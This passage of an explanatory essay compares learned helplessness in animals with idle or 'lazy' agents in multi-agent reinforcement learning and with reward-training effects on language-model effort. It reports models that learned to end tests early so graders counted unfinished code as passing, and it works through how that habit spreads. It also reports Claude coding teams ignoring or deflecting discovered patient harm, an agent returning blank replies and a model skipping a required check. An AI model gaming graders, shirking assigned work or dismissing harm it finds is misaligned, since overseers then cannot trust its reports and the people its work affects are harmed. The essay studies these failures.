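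But Maier and Seligman no longer think this is what happens in animals. The effect wore off after two or three days, which is odd if the animal has learned a lasting fact about the world. Later experiments on rats pointed to serotonin-releasing cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a part of the brainstem. Prolonged shock activates these cells strongly, which produces passivity and fear. If the rat can end the shocks by turning a wheel, its prefrontal cortex detects this and inhibits the cells. On the revised account, passivity is the default response to prolonged shock, and what the animal learns is that it has control.

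The evidence for this is unusually direct. Damaging the serotonin cells or blocking their activity prevents the later passivity, while activating them with a drug produces passivity without any shock. The cells also remain oversensitive for as long as the behavioural effects last. However, *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, a 2025 review, still uses the older description, in which an animal may learn helplessness from repeated failure.

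Some of this behaviour may not require a brain like a rat's. *Inescapable Stress Changes Walking Behavior in Flies* describes earlier experiments in which fruit flies that could not control pulses of heat walked less and took longer to escape. But similar behaviour in flies and rats may have different causes, and flies still have nervous systems.

### Believing that actions do little

Mathematical models of helplessness concern beliefs rather than serotonin, so they could apply to a program. Huys, Vogelstein and Dayan (2008), in *Psychiatry*, treat helplessness as a belief, held before any evidence comes in (a prior), about how unpredictable the results of actions are. Someone who expects an action to have a different result each time has little reason to repeat it just because it worked once.

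A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose an action either works or fails, and an agent starts as if it had already seen *α* successes and *α* failures. After *s* real successes and *f* real failures, it estimates the chance of success as

(*s* + *α*)/(*s* + *f* + 2*α*).

Before the first try, the estimate is 0.5 whatever *α* is. With a small *α*, the agent expects an action to have nearly the same result every time, and with a large *α* it expects something like a coin toss. The table shows the estimate after one try.

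| Prior | After one success | After one failure |
|---|---|---|
| *α* = 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| *α* = 10 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

If success is worth 1 and acting carries a penalty of 0.6, the agent with the small *α* will repeat a successful action. The other agent would need six successes in a row before it expected acting to be worthwhile, but it stops after one. The two agents have the same reward, effort penalty and experience, and differ only in their initial beliefs.

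The second agent also learns little from failure (right-hand column). In *Controllability and Resource-Rational Planning*, Lieder, Goodman and Huys report that their model of helplessness reproduces this pattern in people with major depression, who are less likely than others to repeat a choice after a reward or avoid it after a loss. They also find that mental effort is worth more to an agent that believes it has more control, since planning is useful only if actions affect what happens.

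An agent can predict what its actions will do without being able to control the outcome, though. If every lever in a cage reliably delivers a shock, the animal can predict the result of each one but can't avoid the shock.

### What a program could share with a helpless animal

Baratta and colleagues list other effects of inescapable shock in animals, including disturbed sleep, lower food and water intake, and less social contact. Nothing in the idle car or the silent language model corresponds to these effects, to the serotonin response, or to the recovery after a few days. But a program can also learn to predict that acting makes no difference, and if it stops acting, it can lose the chance to correct that prediction.

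Early success seems to protect both animals and programs. Dogs that first received shocks they could escape still learned to escape after receiving inescapable ones, and the programs that Matheron and colleagues trained always succeeded if they found the reward early enough. The causes differ. In rats, having control changes how the prefrontal cortex responds to later shocks, whereas in the programs, an early reward gave the actor a direction to follow before it drifted too far.

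Researchers could test the comparison by repeating the paired-dog experiment with programs. One agent could end a penalty by choosing the right action, while another would receive the same penalties at the same times whatever it did. Both would then move to a new task in which acting ended the penalty. If acting didn't reduce reward, the second agent would get no more reward for staying idle than for acting. If each action slightly reduced its reward, it would learn to stay still and might never discover that acting could now end the penalty. On the revised account, prolonged shock is enough to make rats passive, even without a penalty for acting.

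## Free-riding and idleness among agents that share a reward

When someone working alone skips a job, it stays undone, but in a team somebody else may do it. A team member can hold back for two reasons. One is free-riding, in which a member gains by leaving work to others because it bears the whole burden of its effort but receives only part of the proceeds. A member may also learn in training that the team scores better when it stays out of the way, even if effort carries no penalty and every member receives the team's full reward. Researchers call such a member a lazy agent, although its idleness lowers its own reward as much as everyone else's.

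### Costly effort with shared proceeds

The four people in section 1 who split their earnings are one case of a general problem. Suppose *n* workers each choose how much effort *e* to put in. The team's output equals its total effort, the workers share it equally, and effort *e* costs the person who makes it *e*²/2. A worker's payoff is then

(total effort)/*n* − *e*²/2.

One more unit of effort adds 1/*n* to the worker's share and *e* to the worker's cost. The worker does best when these are equal, at *e* = 1/*n*. The group receives the full unit, so it does best when everyone chooses *e* = 1. The table gives one worker's payoff in a team of four.

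| What the other three do | Worker chooses 1 | Worker chooses ¼ |
|---|---|---|
| Each chooses 1 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Each chooses ¼ | −0.06 | 0.22 |

The worker is better off choosing ¼ whatever the others do, so all four choose it and end up with 0.22 each instead of 0.50. Workers in larger teams do worse. Total output is *n* × 1/*n* = 1 for a team of any size, so ten people together produce only what one would produce alone.

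Holmström (1982) analysed a more general form of this problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams*. Border's *Moral hazard in teams* sets out the two conditions that cause it: pay can depend only on total output, because nobody can observe who did what, and the payments must add up to that output. Holmström's solution is for someone outside the team to run a pay scheme that breaks the second condition. For example, an owner could pay each of the four workers 1 if output reaches 4, and nothing otherwise. If the other three choose 1, a worker who does the same nets 0.50, and one who does any less gets no pay.

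The threat works only if the owner actually keeps the output when the team falls short, since the workers would rather share it. It also can't get an idle team started, because one person would have to bear a cost of 8 to reach the target alone. According to *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987), such schemes restore full effort among workers who are indifferent to risk, but not generally among those who dislike it.

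### A river that nobody cleans

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) used a video game called Cleanup to see whether learning agents would free-ride. Five agents collect apples in a field, and each agent gets a reward of 1 for every apple it picks. Waste builds up in a nearby river, and the dirtier the river, the more slowly apples grow. Each episode starts with the river too dirty for any apples to grow. Any agent can clear the waste, but it has to leave the field to do so, and the others can pick the apples that grow as a result.

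The game has no penalty for cleaning. A cleaner loses only the chance to pick apples in the meantime, which is the opportunity cost described in section 3. That loss was enough to keep the groups from cooperating when each agent learned only from its own apples.

The researchers then added something like guilt by subtracting a little from an agent's reward whenever it had recently earned more than the others. In groups of five such agents, two regularly cleaned the river and the group collected many more apples. A penalty resembling envy, for earning less than others, did not help. The guilt penalty stopped working when it arrived late. This suggests that the difficulty was partly free-riding and partly learning that cleaning now brings apples later.

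The selfish agents were free-riding, but they don't meet the conditions for shirking in section 1. Nobody assigned them the cleaning, and they may never have learned to do it well.

### Idleness that costs the idler too

An obvious remedy is to give every agent the whole team's reward. In the formula above, each worker's share would rise from 1/*n* to 1, and each would choose *e* = 1. No employer could pay every worker the firm's entire income, but a designer can credit every program with the full reward.

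This removes the motive for free-riding, but Hughes and colleagues describe it as ineffective because of the lazy agent problem. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, illustrate the problem using a two-player football team whose reward is the number of goals it scores. If one player becomes the better shot early in training, it might score from half of its attempts while its partner scores from one in ten. Each time the weaker player shoots instead of passing, the team can expect 0.1 goals instead of 0.5. The weaker player therefore learns to shoot less, so it gets less practice and stays weak while its partner keeps improving. Eventually the weaker player hardly takes part, although the team might score more with two good players.

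The wolf in section 5 also stopped practising before practice could increase its reward. In a team, however, the partner's skill determines how good a player must be for its own attempts to be worthwhile. A player that scored from one shot in ten would have kept shooting if it had been alone, because an average of 0.1 goals per shot is better than none.

Sunehag and colleagues found this kind of laziness when a single learner controlled both agents. If each agent learns separately, it has to work out which rewards it helped to earn, which is known as the credit assignment problem. *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2023) uses a hunting game in which two of four agents must cooperate to catch a prey, and all four then receive a reward of 5. An agent standing in a corner gets the same reward as the two that made the catch,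 so training may make it more likely to stand there. With enough experience the agent could learn that its position made no difference, but its teammates' actions cause most of the variation in its reward and obscure the effect of its own.

### Crediting each agent with what it adds

Sunehag and colleagues tried to solve both problems by having the program learn how to divide up the credit. Their method, value decomposition, estimates the team's future reward as a sum:

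*Q*(team) ≈ *Q*₁ + *Q*₂.

*Q*₁ depends only on what the first agent has seen and done, and *Q*₂ only on what the second has. Training adjusts both until their sum predicts the team's reward. Suppose the team earns 5 whenever the first agent delivers an item. Only that agent's observations show that a delivery is close, so the prediction is best when *Q*₁ rises just before a delivery and *Q*₂ does not. The second agent then gets no credit for standing idle.

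They tested the method on seven versions of three two-player games, with ten training runs for each. On average, every design that used value decomposition did much better than separate learners or a single learner without it. In the hardest version of a fetching game, where the agents had to share one narrow corridor, the basic method still produced a lazy agent. Using the same network for both agents solved this, presumably because each could then do whatever the other learned. Later methods also divide up the team's value. QMIX, for example, replaces the simple sum with a more flexible combination, as *Learning to Coordinate via Multiple Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes.

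Another approach is to ask what the team would have earned without the agent:

contribution = reward with the agent − reward without it.

*Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Ayvaz, Cheng and Hao, 2023) applies this to simulated cars that learn to cause accidents, so that engineers can find weaknesses in a self-driving car. A car so far away that removing it would not change the accident should get no credit. Cars trained this way caused crashes considerably more effectively than cars that all received the same reward.

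In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) do the same for two language models that solve mathematics problems together. One model, the Thinker, writes out its reasoning, and the other, the Solver, reads it and gives the answer. To find out what the Thinker added, the researchers also have the Solver answer alone. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the Thinker earns 1 if its reasoning turned a wrong answer into a right one, 0 if it made no difference, and −1 if it turned a right answer into a wrong one.

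On MATH500 (500 problems), this raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points over a shared reward in all four models tested. On AMC23, which has only 40 questions, three of the models improved by 10 to 15 points and the other fell by 12.5. With a different training algorithm, another model did worse on MATH500, scoring 84.4% instead of 87.0%. One likely reason for the mixed results is that a Thinker whose partner seldom needs help nearly always earns 0. That reward no longer encourages idleness, but the Thinker learns little from it about how to be useful.

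Working out what would have happened without each agent also takes extra computation. In their hunting game, Pina and colleagues use a rule that needs less computation, rewarding an agent for a catch only if a prey was in its view just beforehand. They report that the team and its individual members both improved, though an agent could still get the reward by watching. In large teams, an agent's contribution may depend on who else is present, and the fairest calculation, the Shapley value, averages it over every possible smaller team. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), it is an open question whether even approximations of the Shapley value are practical for teams of a hundred or more language models.

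### A language model that returned blanks

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found a lazy agent in another pair of language-model agents that solved mathematics problems. A meta-thinking agent plans the solution and monitors progress, and a reasoning agent carries out the steps. Both agents are the same network, given different instructions. They take turns, and training rewards both when the final answer is right.

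One problem asked how many ways there are to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The meta-thinking agent accounted for the repeated L but not the repeated E, and calculated 2,520. The reasoning agent returned a blank. The meta-thinking agent then declared the problem finished, and the reasoning agent answered 2,520. The correct answer is 1,260. A pair trained with the researchers' remedy answered correctly because the reasoning agent listed the letters and identified both repeated letters.

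To measure how much each agent contributed, the researchers blocked the network from using one of that agent's messages when it produced the next message. They then used KL divergence to measure how much the block changed the network's predictions for that next message. The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical and grows as they differ more, so a blank message or a mere summary should score low. A high score shows only that a message had influence, and a misleading message could score high too.

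| Agents | Influence of the reasoning agent | Correct on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Substantial | 75.0% |
| Trained together | Far below its partner's | 74.4% |
| Trained, then told not to give trivial replies | Higher, but below the untrained level | 75.6% |
| Trained with the remedy | Grew during training | 78.4% |

The first three scores differ by at most six problems, so they are weak evidence. The change in influence during one training run is better evidence. The reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while its partner's grew.

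The reasoning agent nearly meets all four conditions for shirking. It contributed before training, its instructions told it to reason step by step, it returned blanks, and it did more after a change of instructions or training. The main doubt is whether its partner had left it anything to do. In the ELLIPSE problem, the meta-thinking agent had already done the calculation, but it had made a mistake that a check would have caught. The new instructions also told the meta-thinking agent to leave the final answer to its partner, so the reasoning agent may have done more partly because it had more to do.

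Zhang and colleagues attribute the blank replies to the training formula, which averages over the turns in each attempt. Suppose two attempts reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in six. Each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the short attempt and 1/6 in the long one, so, other things being equal, training encourages the choices in the short attempt three times as strongly. Early in training, attempts with blank or copied replies took fewer turns than the others, so the formula would have favoured them. Free-riding does not explain the blank replies, because the reward did not penalise writing more and both agents were the same network.

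The argument has a gap, because the same weights also apply to failed attempts. Zhang and colleagues write that training penalises short failures less than long ones, but their formula implies the opposite. The averaging should therefore favour short attempts only if enough of them succeed. Removing the averaging reduced the laziness but did not eliminate it, so it was probably not the only cause.

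The full remedy has two more parts. It rewards messages that influence what follows, averaging over similar messages in different attempts so that the result depends less on wording. It also trains the reasoning agent to discard its earlier work and start again when it has gone wrong. In a model with 7 billion weights, the average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 52.0% with the original training to 58.4% with the full remedy. A single model trained alone scored 55.1%, so the pair had done worse than one model before the remedy. On a set of olympiad problems, the full remedy scored 52.3%, compared with 45.3% without the influence reward, 47.9% with the original averaging restored, and 50.6% without restarts.

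### Work that belongs to nobody

Teams of language models that were not trained together can also leave work undone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude models with teams of nine copies of the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the teams, a manager divided the job into eight parts and gave each to a different coder.

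The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 would cost an average of $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how many cases to miss to save money.

The teams' programs caught a smaller share of cases than a single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6. For the two weaker models, it was about 5 points or less. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. More capable models were therefore not consistently better or worse in teams.

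Missing more cases does not show that agents did less work, because it also saved money, which was one of the goals. The transcripts are more relevant. Another Claude model read them and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program, discovered that it harmed patients, and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents. When they did discover harm, they were more likely to ignore it, excuse it or treat it as another agent's problem. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies.

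Across all the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams. After the researchers adjusted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes, the difference was only 4 points and no longer statistically significant. We would expect this if diffusion of responsibility caused most of the gap. However, the model that read the transcripts was also given the outcome of each run, which may have influenced its judgements, although it had to support them with quotations. Also, in the news task, the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model, Opus 4.7.

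Having the agents review one another's work was not a reliable remedy, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program did not reliably help either. A group chat helped somewhat in the sepsis task, but only with two of the models.

Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a document from the manager setting out what a safe program had to do. In the sepsis task, this combination brought teams of every model back to the level of a single agent. The document alone seems to have helped by making each coder more cautious, but it did not lead teams to test more.

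None of the coders clearly shirked. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that it can be sensible for an agent to keep to its own part, because taking on work outside its instructions can also do damage. The team was supposed to make a safe program, but the manager had not assigned any coder to check the whole program, so the team could fall short of its assignment even if every coder did everything it was told. A safety lead that skipped the tests would be a much clearer case of shirking.

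### Social loafing and imitation

Social loafing is people's tendency to try less hard in a group than alone. One suggested reason is that nobody in a group can tell who did what, which is also one of the conditions behind Holmström's result. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, tested the effect of anonymity on 120 people who played Cleanup in groups of five. In some rounds, each player had a different colour and everyone could see how much the others had recently cleaned. In other rounds, a player's companions all looked alike. People cleaned less when they were anonymous, and their groups earned less. The experiment did not compare people in groups with people working alone, so it tested one likely cause of loafing rather than loafing itself.

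Artificial agents showed the same pattern, but only after the researchers gave them a concern for reputation by penalizing them for cleaning less than the group average. In the anonymous rounds, these agents received scrambled information about who had cleaned. The researchers doubt that anonymity would affect other programs that cooperate in Cleanup. A concern for reputation is therefore enough to produce the human pattern, but the agents did not develop that concern themselves.

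Lazy agents are less like human loafers than their name suggests. The weak football player saves no effort by standing aside, and identifying it to its teammates would not help, because it lacks practice.

The language models look more like people, and they learned from human writing, in which people often treat a problem as somebody else's. Imitation cannot explain the selfish agents in Cleanup or the lazy agents that Sunehag and colleagues trained, because those programs had no human examples to copy. It is also a poor explanation for the empty replies that Zhang and colleagues found, because the reasoning agent had already learned from human writing before the joint training, when it was still contributing. At most, that writing supplied the empty or agreeable replies that training then made more common.

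Imitation is a more plausible explanation for the coding teams, because their members neglected the program as a whole even though the experiment never trained them together. But a model trained to follow instructions closely might also keep to its own part, even if it had never read about human teams. Researchers could test this by giving a lone agent one part of the sepsis program without mentioning any teammates. If it ignored faults in the rest as often as the coders did, the narrow assignment would be enough to explain the neglect. If it checked the whole program more often than they did, the presence of teammates would matter, as it does for people, and imitation would be a stronger candidate.

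## How reward training raises or lowers a language model's effort

A language model that works alone has no teammate to leave tasks to, but reward training can still change how much work it does. Developers sometimes do this deliberately, for example by giving long answers lower scores to save computing time. They measure length in tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

### A penalty for length

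Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and every thousand tokens subtracts *c*. An answer of *L* thousand tokens then scores 1 − *cL* if it is right and −*cL* if it is wrong. A short wrong answer beats a long right one when

*c* · (*L*(long) − *L*(short)) > 1.

If *c* is 0.1, a wrong answer scores higher than a right one only when the right answer is more than 10,000 tokens longer. For example, a right answer of 12,000 tokens scores −0.2, while a wrong one of 1,000 tokens scores −0.1.

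Guessing can pay well before that point, because some guesses are right. Suppose a model can work through a problem in 5,000 tokens with an 80% chance of success, or guess in 500 tokens with a 40% chance. Working averages 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and guessing averages 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35. Training will favour guessing, although a right answer that the model worked out still scores more than a wrong guess (0.5 against −0.05). If *p* is the chance of success, the shorter method wins whenever

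*p*(long) − *p*(short) < *c* · (*L*(long) − *L*(short)).

A model that learns to guess in this way is shirking if the user asked for a careful solution. It can work through the problem, and training would teach it to do so if *c* were 0.08 instead of 0.1.

Some developers try to avoid this by penalising length only in right answers. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) gives a wrong answer 0 whatever its length, and penalises long answers more on easy problems than on hard ones. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) has the model attempt each question several times and adjusts the score of each right answer by

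−*α*(1 − e^(−*αδ*)) · (*L* − mean)/(standard deviation),

where *δ* is the number of right answers, *α* sets the strength of the penalty, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the right answers' lengths. If *α* is 0.2, an answer one standard deviation longer than average loses 0.07 when two attempts were right and 0.16 when eight were. An attempt that exceeds the maximum length scores −1, which is worse than a wrong answer. A model that is about to run out of room therefore does better to stop and guess.

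*Learning When to Stop* (2025) centres its length penalty on zero, so the bonuses for short right answers cancel the deductions for long ones. Only better accuracy can then raise a group's total reward, which is meant to stop the model from sacrificing accuracy for brevity. But training favours attempts that score above the others in their group, regardless of the total. Suppose a group contains ten careful attempts, eight of them right, and ten hasty ones, seven of them right. If a hasty right answer scores 0.2 more than a careful one, the hasty attempts average 0.77 and the careful ones 0.73, so training makes hasty attempts more likely. Once every attempt is hasty, the bonus disappears and the group's average reward falls from 0.75 to 0.70.

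When length penalties reduce accuracy, they tend to do so on hard problems. In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) discuss two 2025 studies of length penalties and conclude that uniform penalties often hurt performance on problems that need long reasoning.

### A penalty for using tools

Developers also penalise tool calls, because searches and program runs take time and sometimes money. In *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement*, Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on models that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They compared ordinary reinforcement learning with OTC-PO, a 2025 method that rewards models for answering correctly with fewer calls.

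| Model and type of question | Calls, no penalty | Calls, penalty | Correct, no penalty | Correct, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, several facts needed | 3.16 | 2.06 | 45.4% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, one fact needed | 1.41 | 1.02 | 55.0% | 54.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, several facts needed | 3.77 | 1.56 | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one fact needed | 1.05 | 1.00 | 54.0% | 53.9% |

The penalty removed unnecessary calls on simple questions, but on questions that required several facts, it also removed some that the models needed. The researchers were promoting a rival method, but the pattern is the same in both models.

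The timing of a penalty may matter as well as its size. Chen, Tang and colleagues warn that strong penalties for using tools early in training may lead a model to avoid tools instead of learning when they help. They did not test this by starting the penalty at different times, but it is plausible. A model that gains little from tools at first could learn to avoid them before it learns to use them, like the car in section 5 that stayed in the valley.

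They did test the size of the penalty, and found that a moderate one improved performance while an overly large one could reduce accuracy. Their own method multiplies the reward for a right answer by

*d* + (1 − *d*) · e^(−*β*(*n* − *n*(min))),

where *d* is the share of attempts at the question that failed, *n* is the number of tool calls, *n*(min) is the fewest calls in any right attempt, and *β* sets the strength. Suppose *β* is 1 and a right attempt made two more calls than necessary. If 12 of 16 attempts were right, it keeps 35% of its reward. If only 2 of 16 were right, it keeps 89%. The penalty is therefore weak early in training, when the model fails at most questions, and grows as the model improves. The engineers in section 5 who trained a walking robot got a similar effect by raising its penalties gradually.

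### Longer and shorter answers without a penalty

Training can lengthen or shorten a model's answers even when the reward doesn't depend on their length, because of how it turns scores into changes in the model. A widely used algorithm called GRPO has the model attempt each question several times. It calculates each attempt's advantage, which is the attempt's score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of four attempts are right and score 1, and the other two score 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right attempts have an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1. Training then makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

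*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that GRPO also divides each attempt's effect by its number of tokens, much as the formula that led to the blank replies in section 6 averaged over turns. The table shows the resulting weight on each token.

| Attempt | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Wrong | −0.01 | −0.001 |

Over time, this favours short answers when the model is right and long ones when it is wrong.

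The division may have begun as a programming habit. Liu and colleagues found it in all five of the open-source versions they examined of PPO, an older algorithm whose published formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from the first stage of training, in which models learn to predict text in blocks of equal length. Dividing by length treats those blocks equally, but answers vary in length, so it gives some more weight than others.

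They then trained a 1.5-billion-weight model with and without the division. With it, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Without it, length levelled off and wrong answers became much shorter, with no loss of accuracy. They also stopped dividing by the standard deviation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. But *RL in Name Only?* (2025) derives the same bias independently, and reports that a model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote more than one trained only on right answers. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that a hard training set also favours longer answers until the model can solve most of the questions, because until then most of its attempts are wrong.

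### The sign of the reward

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, found a related effect in PPO. Like DDPG in section 5, PPO trains a critic to predict the reward. Let *R* be the final reward minus what the critic predicted just before the end. At a common setting, each token gets 95% as much credit as the token after it. The credit therefore adds up to about *R*/(1 − 0.95) = 20*R*, however long the answer is. Averaged over an answer of *T* tokens, this is

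20*R*/*T*.

If *R* is −0.5, the average is −0.01 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and −0.001 for one of 10,000, so a failing model is penalised less for a longer answer. If *R* is 0.5, both averages become positive, and the shorter answer is encouraged more.

To test this, they trained a model on four olympiad problems it never solved, so every attempt scored −0.5. Its answers grew longer during training. When they trained it on problems it solved between 16% and 38% of the time, its answers became shorter as its accuracy rose. On this account, reasoning models write long answers partly as a side effect of training on problems the models fail to solve.

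The mathematical result assumes that *R* has the same sign as the reward. If a model always scores −0.5, a good critic should learn to predict −0.5, and *R* should shrink towards zero. In theory, the pressure to write more would then fade.

Fatemi and colleagues agree with Liu and colleagues that GRPO favours long wrong answers and short right ones, but dispute that dividing by answer length is the cause. They object that a longer answer also has more tokens to add up. They attribute the pattern instead to the marker that ends an answer, which training makes less likely after a failure and more likely after a success. The objection is correct about the total, but the division still matters, because giving an answer an advantage of *A* and dividing by its length *T* has the same effect as giving it an advantage of *A*/*T* without dividing. The argument about the end marker is incomplete because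 training also makes every other token in a failed answer less likely, and each of those tokens continued the answer.

A longer answer does not necessarily reflect more diligence. One model used an average of 3,518 tokens on the mathematics problems it got right and 11,519 on those it got wrong. Further training on just eight problems, with no length penalty, cut its average answer on a 500-problem test from 4,842 tokens to 1,965, and its accuracy fell from 84.2% to 81.0%. Across three mathematics tests and two models, accuracy fell by 1.2 to 3.2 percentage points, but it rose on a broader science test. Most of the missing text was evidently unnecessary, so leaving it out was not shirking.

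Some models shortened their answers much more than that. When Fatemi and colleagues used GRPO on the four unsolvable problems, the answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Every attempt scored 0, so every advantage was zero and the reward neither encouraged nor discouraged giving up. The only remaining influence was a penalty for moving away from the original model, and that penalty was probably smaller for short answers.

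*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar collapse in a model that answers questions about sound recordings. Under ordinary GRPO, its answers shrank almost to nothing because it could earn the reward without writing any reasoning. When the researchers also rewarded the reasoning, the answers grew uncontrollably, and they had to add a length penalty to stabilise them.

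### Why training can discourage tool calls

Training can discourage a model from using tools even when tool calls carry no penalty. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) traces this to how GRPO assigns credit in multi-turn tasks, where a model can run a program, read the result and continue. The reward depends only on the final answer, and every token in a run gets the same advantage, including those in tool calls that worked.

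Suppose a model attempts a problem four times. Three runs reach the right answer in 2 turns each, with an average of 20 tool tokens (the tokens that make up tool calls) per turn. The fourth takes 4 turns, with 40 tool tokens per turn, and gets the answer wrong. The version of GRPO in the paper counts each run's reward once for every turn:

1. There are 10 turns, of which 6 belong to right runs, so the average reward is 0.6.
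2. The standard deviation is √(0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.49.
3. The advantage is (1 − 0.6)/0.49 ≈ 0.82 in right runs and (0 − 0.6)/0.49 ≈ −1.22 in the wrong one.
4. The right runs contain 3 × 2 × 20 = 120 tool tokens, with a total advantage of about 98.
5. The wrong run contains 4 × 40 = 160 tool tokens, with a total advantage of about −196.

The sum is about −98. On balance, training discourages the tool calls, although three of the four runs succeeded. In general, the sum is

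*M* · *σ* · (*m*(right) − *m*(wrong)),

where *M* is the number of turns, *σ* is the standard deviation, and each *m* is the average number of tool tokens per turn. The sign depends only on whether right or wrong runs have more tool tokens per turn. If the wrong run in the example had also used 20 per turn, the sum would be zero.

Wrong runs may have more tool tokens because models try again when a call fails. One trained model made another call after 89% of failed first calls and 12% of successful ones. If the final answer is wrong, training discourages the retry too, even if the retry worked. Long runs also carry more weight, because the algorithm averages over all tokens instead of weighting each run equally. In 74% of training batches, this weighting alone turned the total credit for tool calls from positive to negative.

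The researchers followed a model with 3 billion weights through 500 training steps. Its accuracy rose to 39% at step 200 and then fell to 27%, below the 35% of a model trained without tools. The share of tool calls that ran successfully fell from 69% in the first 200 steps to 48% in the last 300, while the share of runs that used a tool stayed broadly stable, at 68% and then 72%. The model still made the calls but got worse at writing them, so this is not yet shirking. This may be because most tool tokens are program code, so discouraging them can damage the code without stopping the model from starting a call.

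One of the paper's comparison models comes closer to shirking. Its instructions required it to run a program at least once to check its reasoning before answering. During 100 training steps with an existing method, ReTool, it did so in only 1.5% of runs. It could write working calls, since 580 of the 730 it made ran successfully. The same starting model, trained with the paper's own method, used a tool in 76% of runs. The two were almost equally accurate during training (49% and 48%), so skipping the check did not reduce the reward.

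The model may not have been able to do the assigned work at the start. Before training, its average accuracy fell from 21% to 6% when it was asked to use a tool. It may therefore have started answering directly to avoid a tool it used badly.

The paper's remedy raises the advantage of tool tokens whenever their average advantage is negative, compares runs with and without tools, and retrains the model on calls from successful runs. It increased average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 28.6% with the original algorithm to 33.2%. Removing only the advantage adjustment reduced the gain by 3.0 points, which supports the paper's explanation, although the researchers trained each version only once.

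### Training that multiplies needless calls

In other experiments, training led models to use tools too much. Chen, Zong and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly with zero, one or two searches near the start of training, and asked them again 220 training steps later. The model now searched substantially more in all three groups. Many answers were still right, but some were now wrong because the extra searches had returned misleading text. Chen, Tang and colleagues describe a trained model that called tools even for elementary arithmetic.

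Reversing the numbers in the earlier example shows how this could happen. If the right runs had 40 tool tokens per turn and the wrong run had 20, the sum would be about +98, and training would encourage tool calls. It would encourage needless calls in the right runs as much as useful ones, because they all share the same advantage. The same formula can therefore push a model towards tools or away from them, depending on which runs contain more tool tokens. Neither team measured credit this way, so this is only a possible explanation.

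A model can search less without shirking, because some searches aren't useful. Chen, Zong and colleagues had a model attempt each question with and without a search tool. If it could succeed without searching, they trained it on an answer that used no search. If it succeeded only with the tool, they trained it on the correct attempt that used the fewest searches. On questions that required several facts, this cut the average number of searches from 3.16 to 2.60 and raised accuracy from 45.4% to 46.8%.

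The second kind of example, in which searching was necessary, was essential. Without it, the model learned to search less but did not learn when searching was still needed. It made only 2.15 searches per question, and its accuracy fell to 43.6%, below that of ordinary training.

### Rewards for apparent completion

All these calculations assume that the grader can recognise good work. But a grader often checks for something that usually accompanies good work, and a model can learn to produce that instead.

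*A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that models trained to imitate people's judgements gave longer answers higher scores, and that training with PPO on those scores made answers much longer. A model trained this way can look more thorough without doing any more useful work.

In programming tasks, a grader can give full reward for unfinished work. It typically runs a set of tests on the model's code and gives full reward if the run ends without reporting a failure, which can also happen when the run stops before the tests finish. In 2025, researchers reported that models had learned during training to exploit this by writing code that ended the tests early.

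The advantage formula shows how such a habit can spread. Suppose a model attempts a task eight times. In seven attempts it tries to write a working program, and two of these pass the tests. In the other attempt it ends the tests early, and the grader counts that as a pass too. With three passes out of eight, each pass has an advantage of 1.29 and each failure −0.77. The early exit gets the full 1.29, while the seven genuine attempts average

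(2 × 1.29 − 5 × 0.77)/7 ≈ −0.18.

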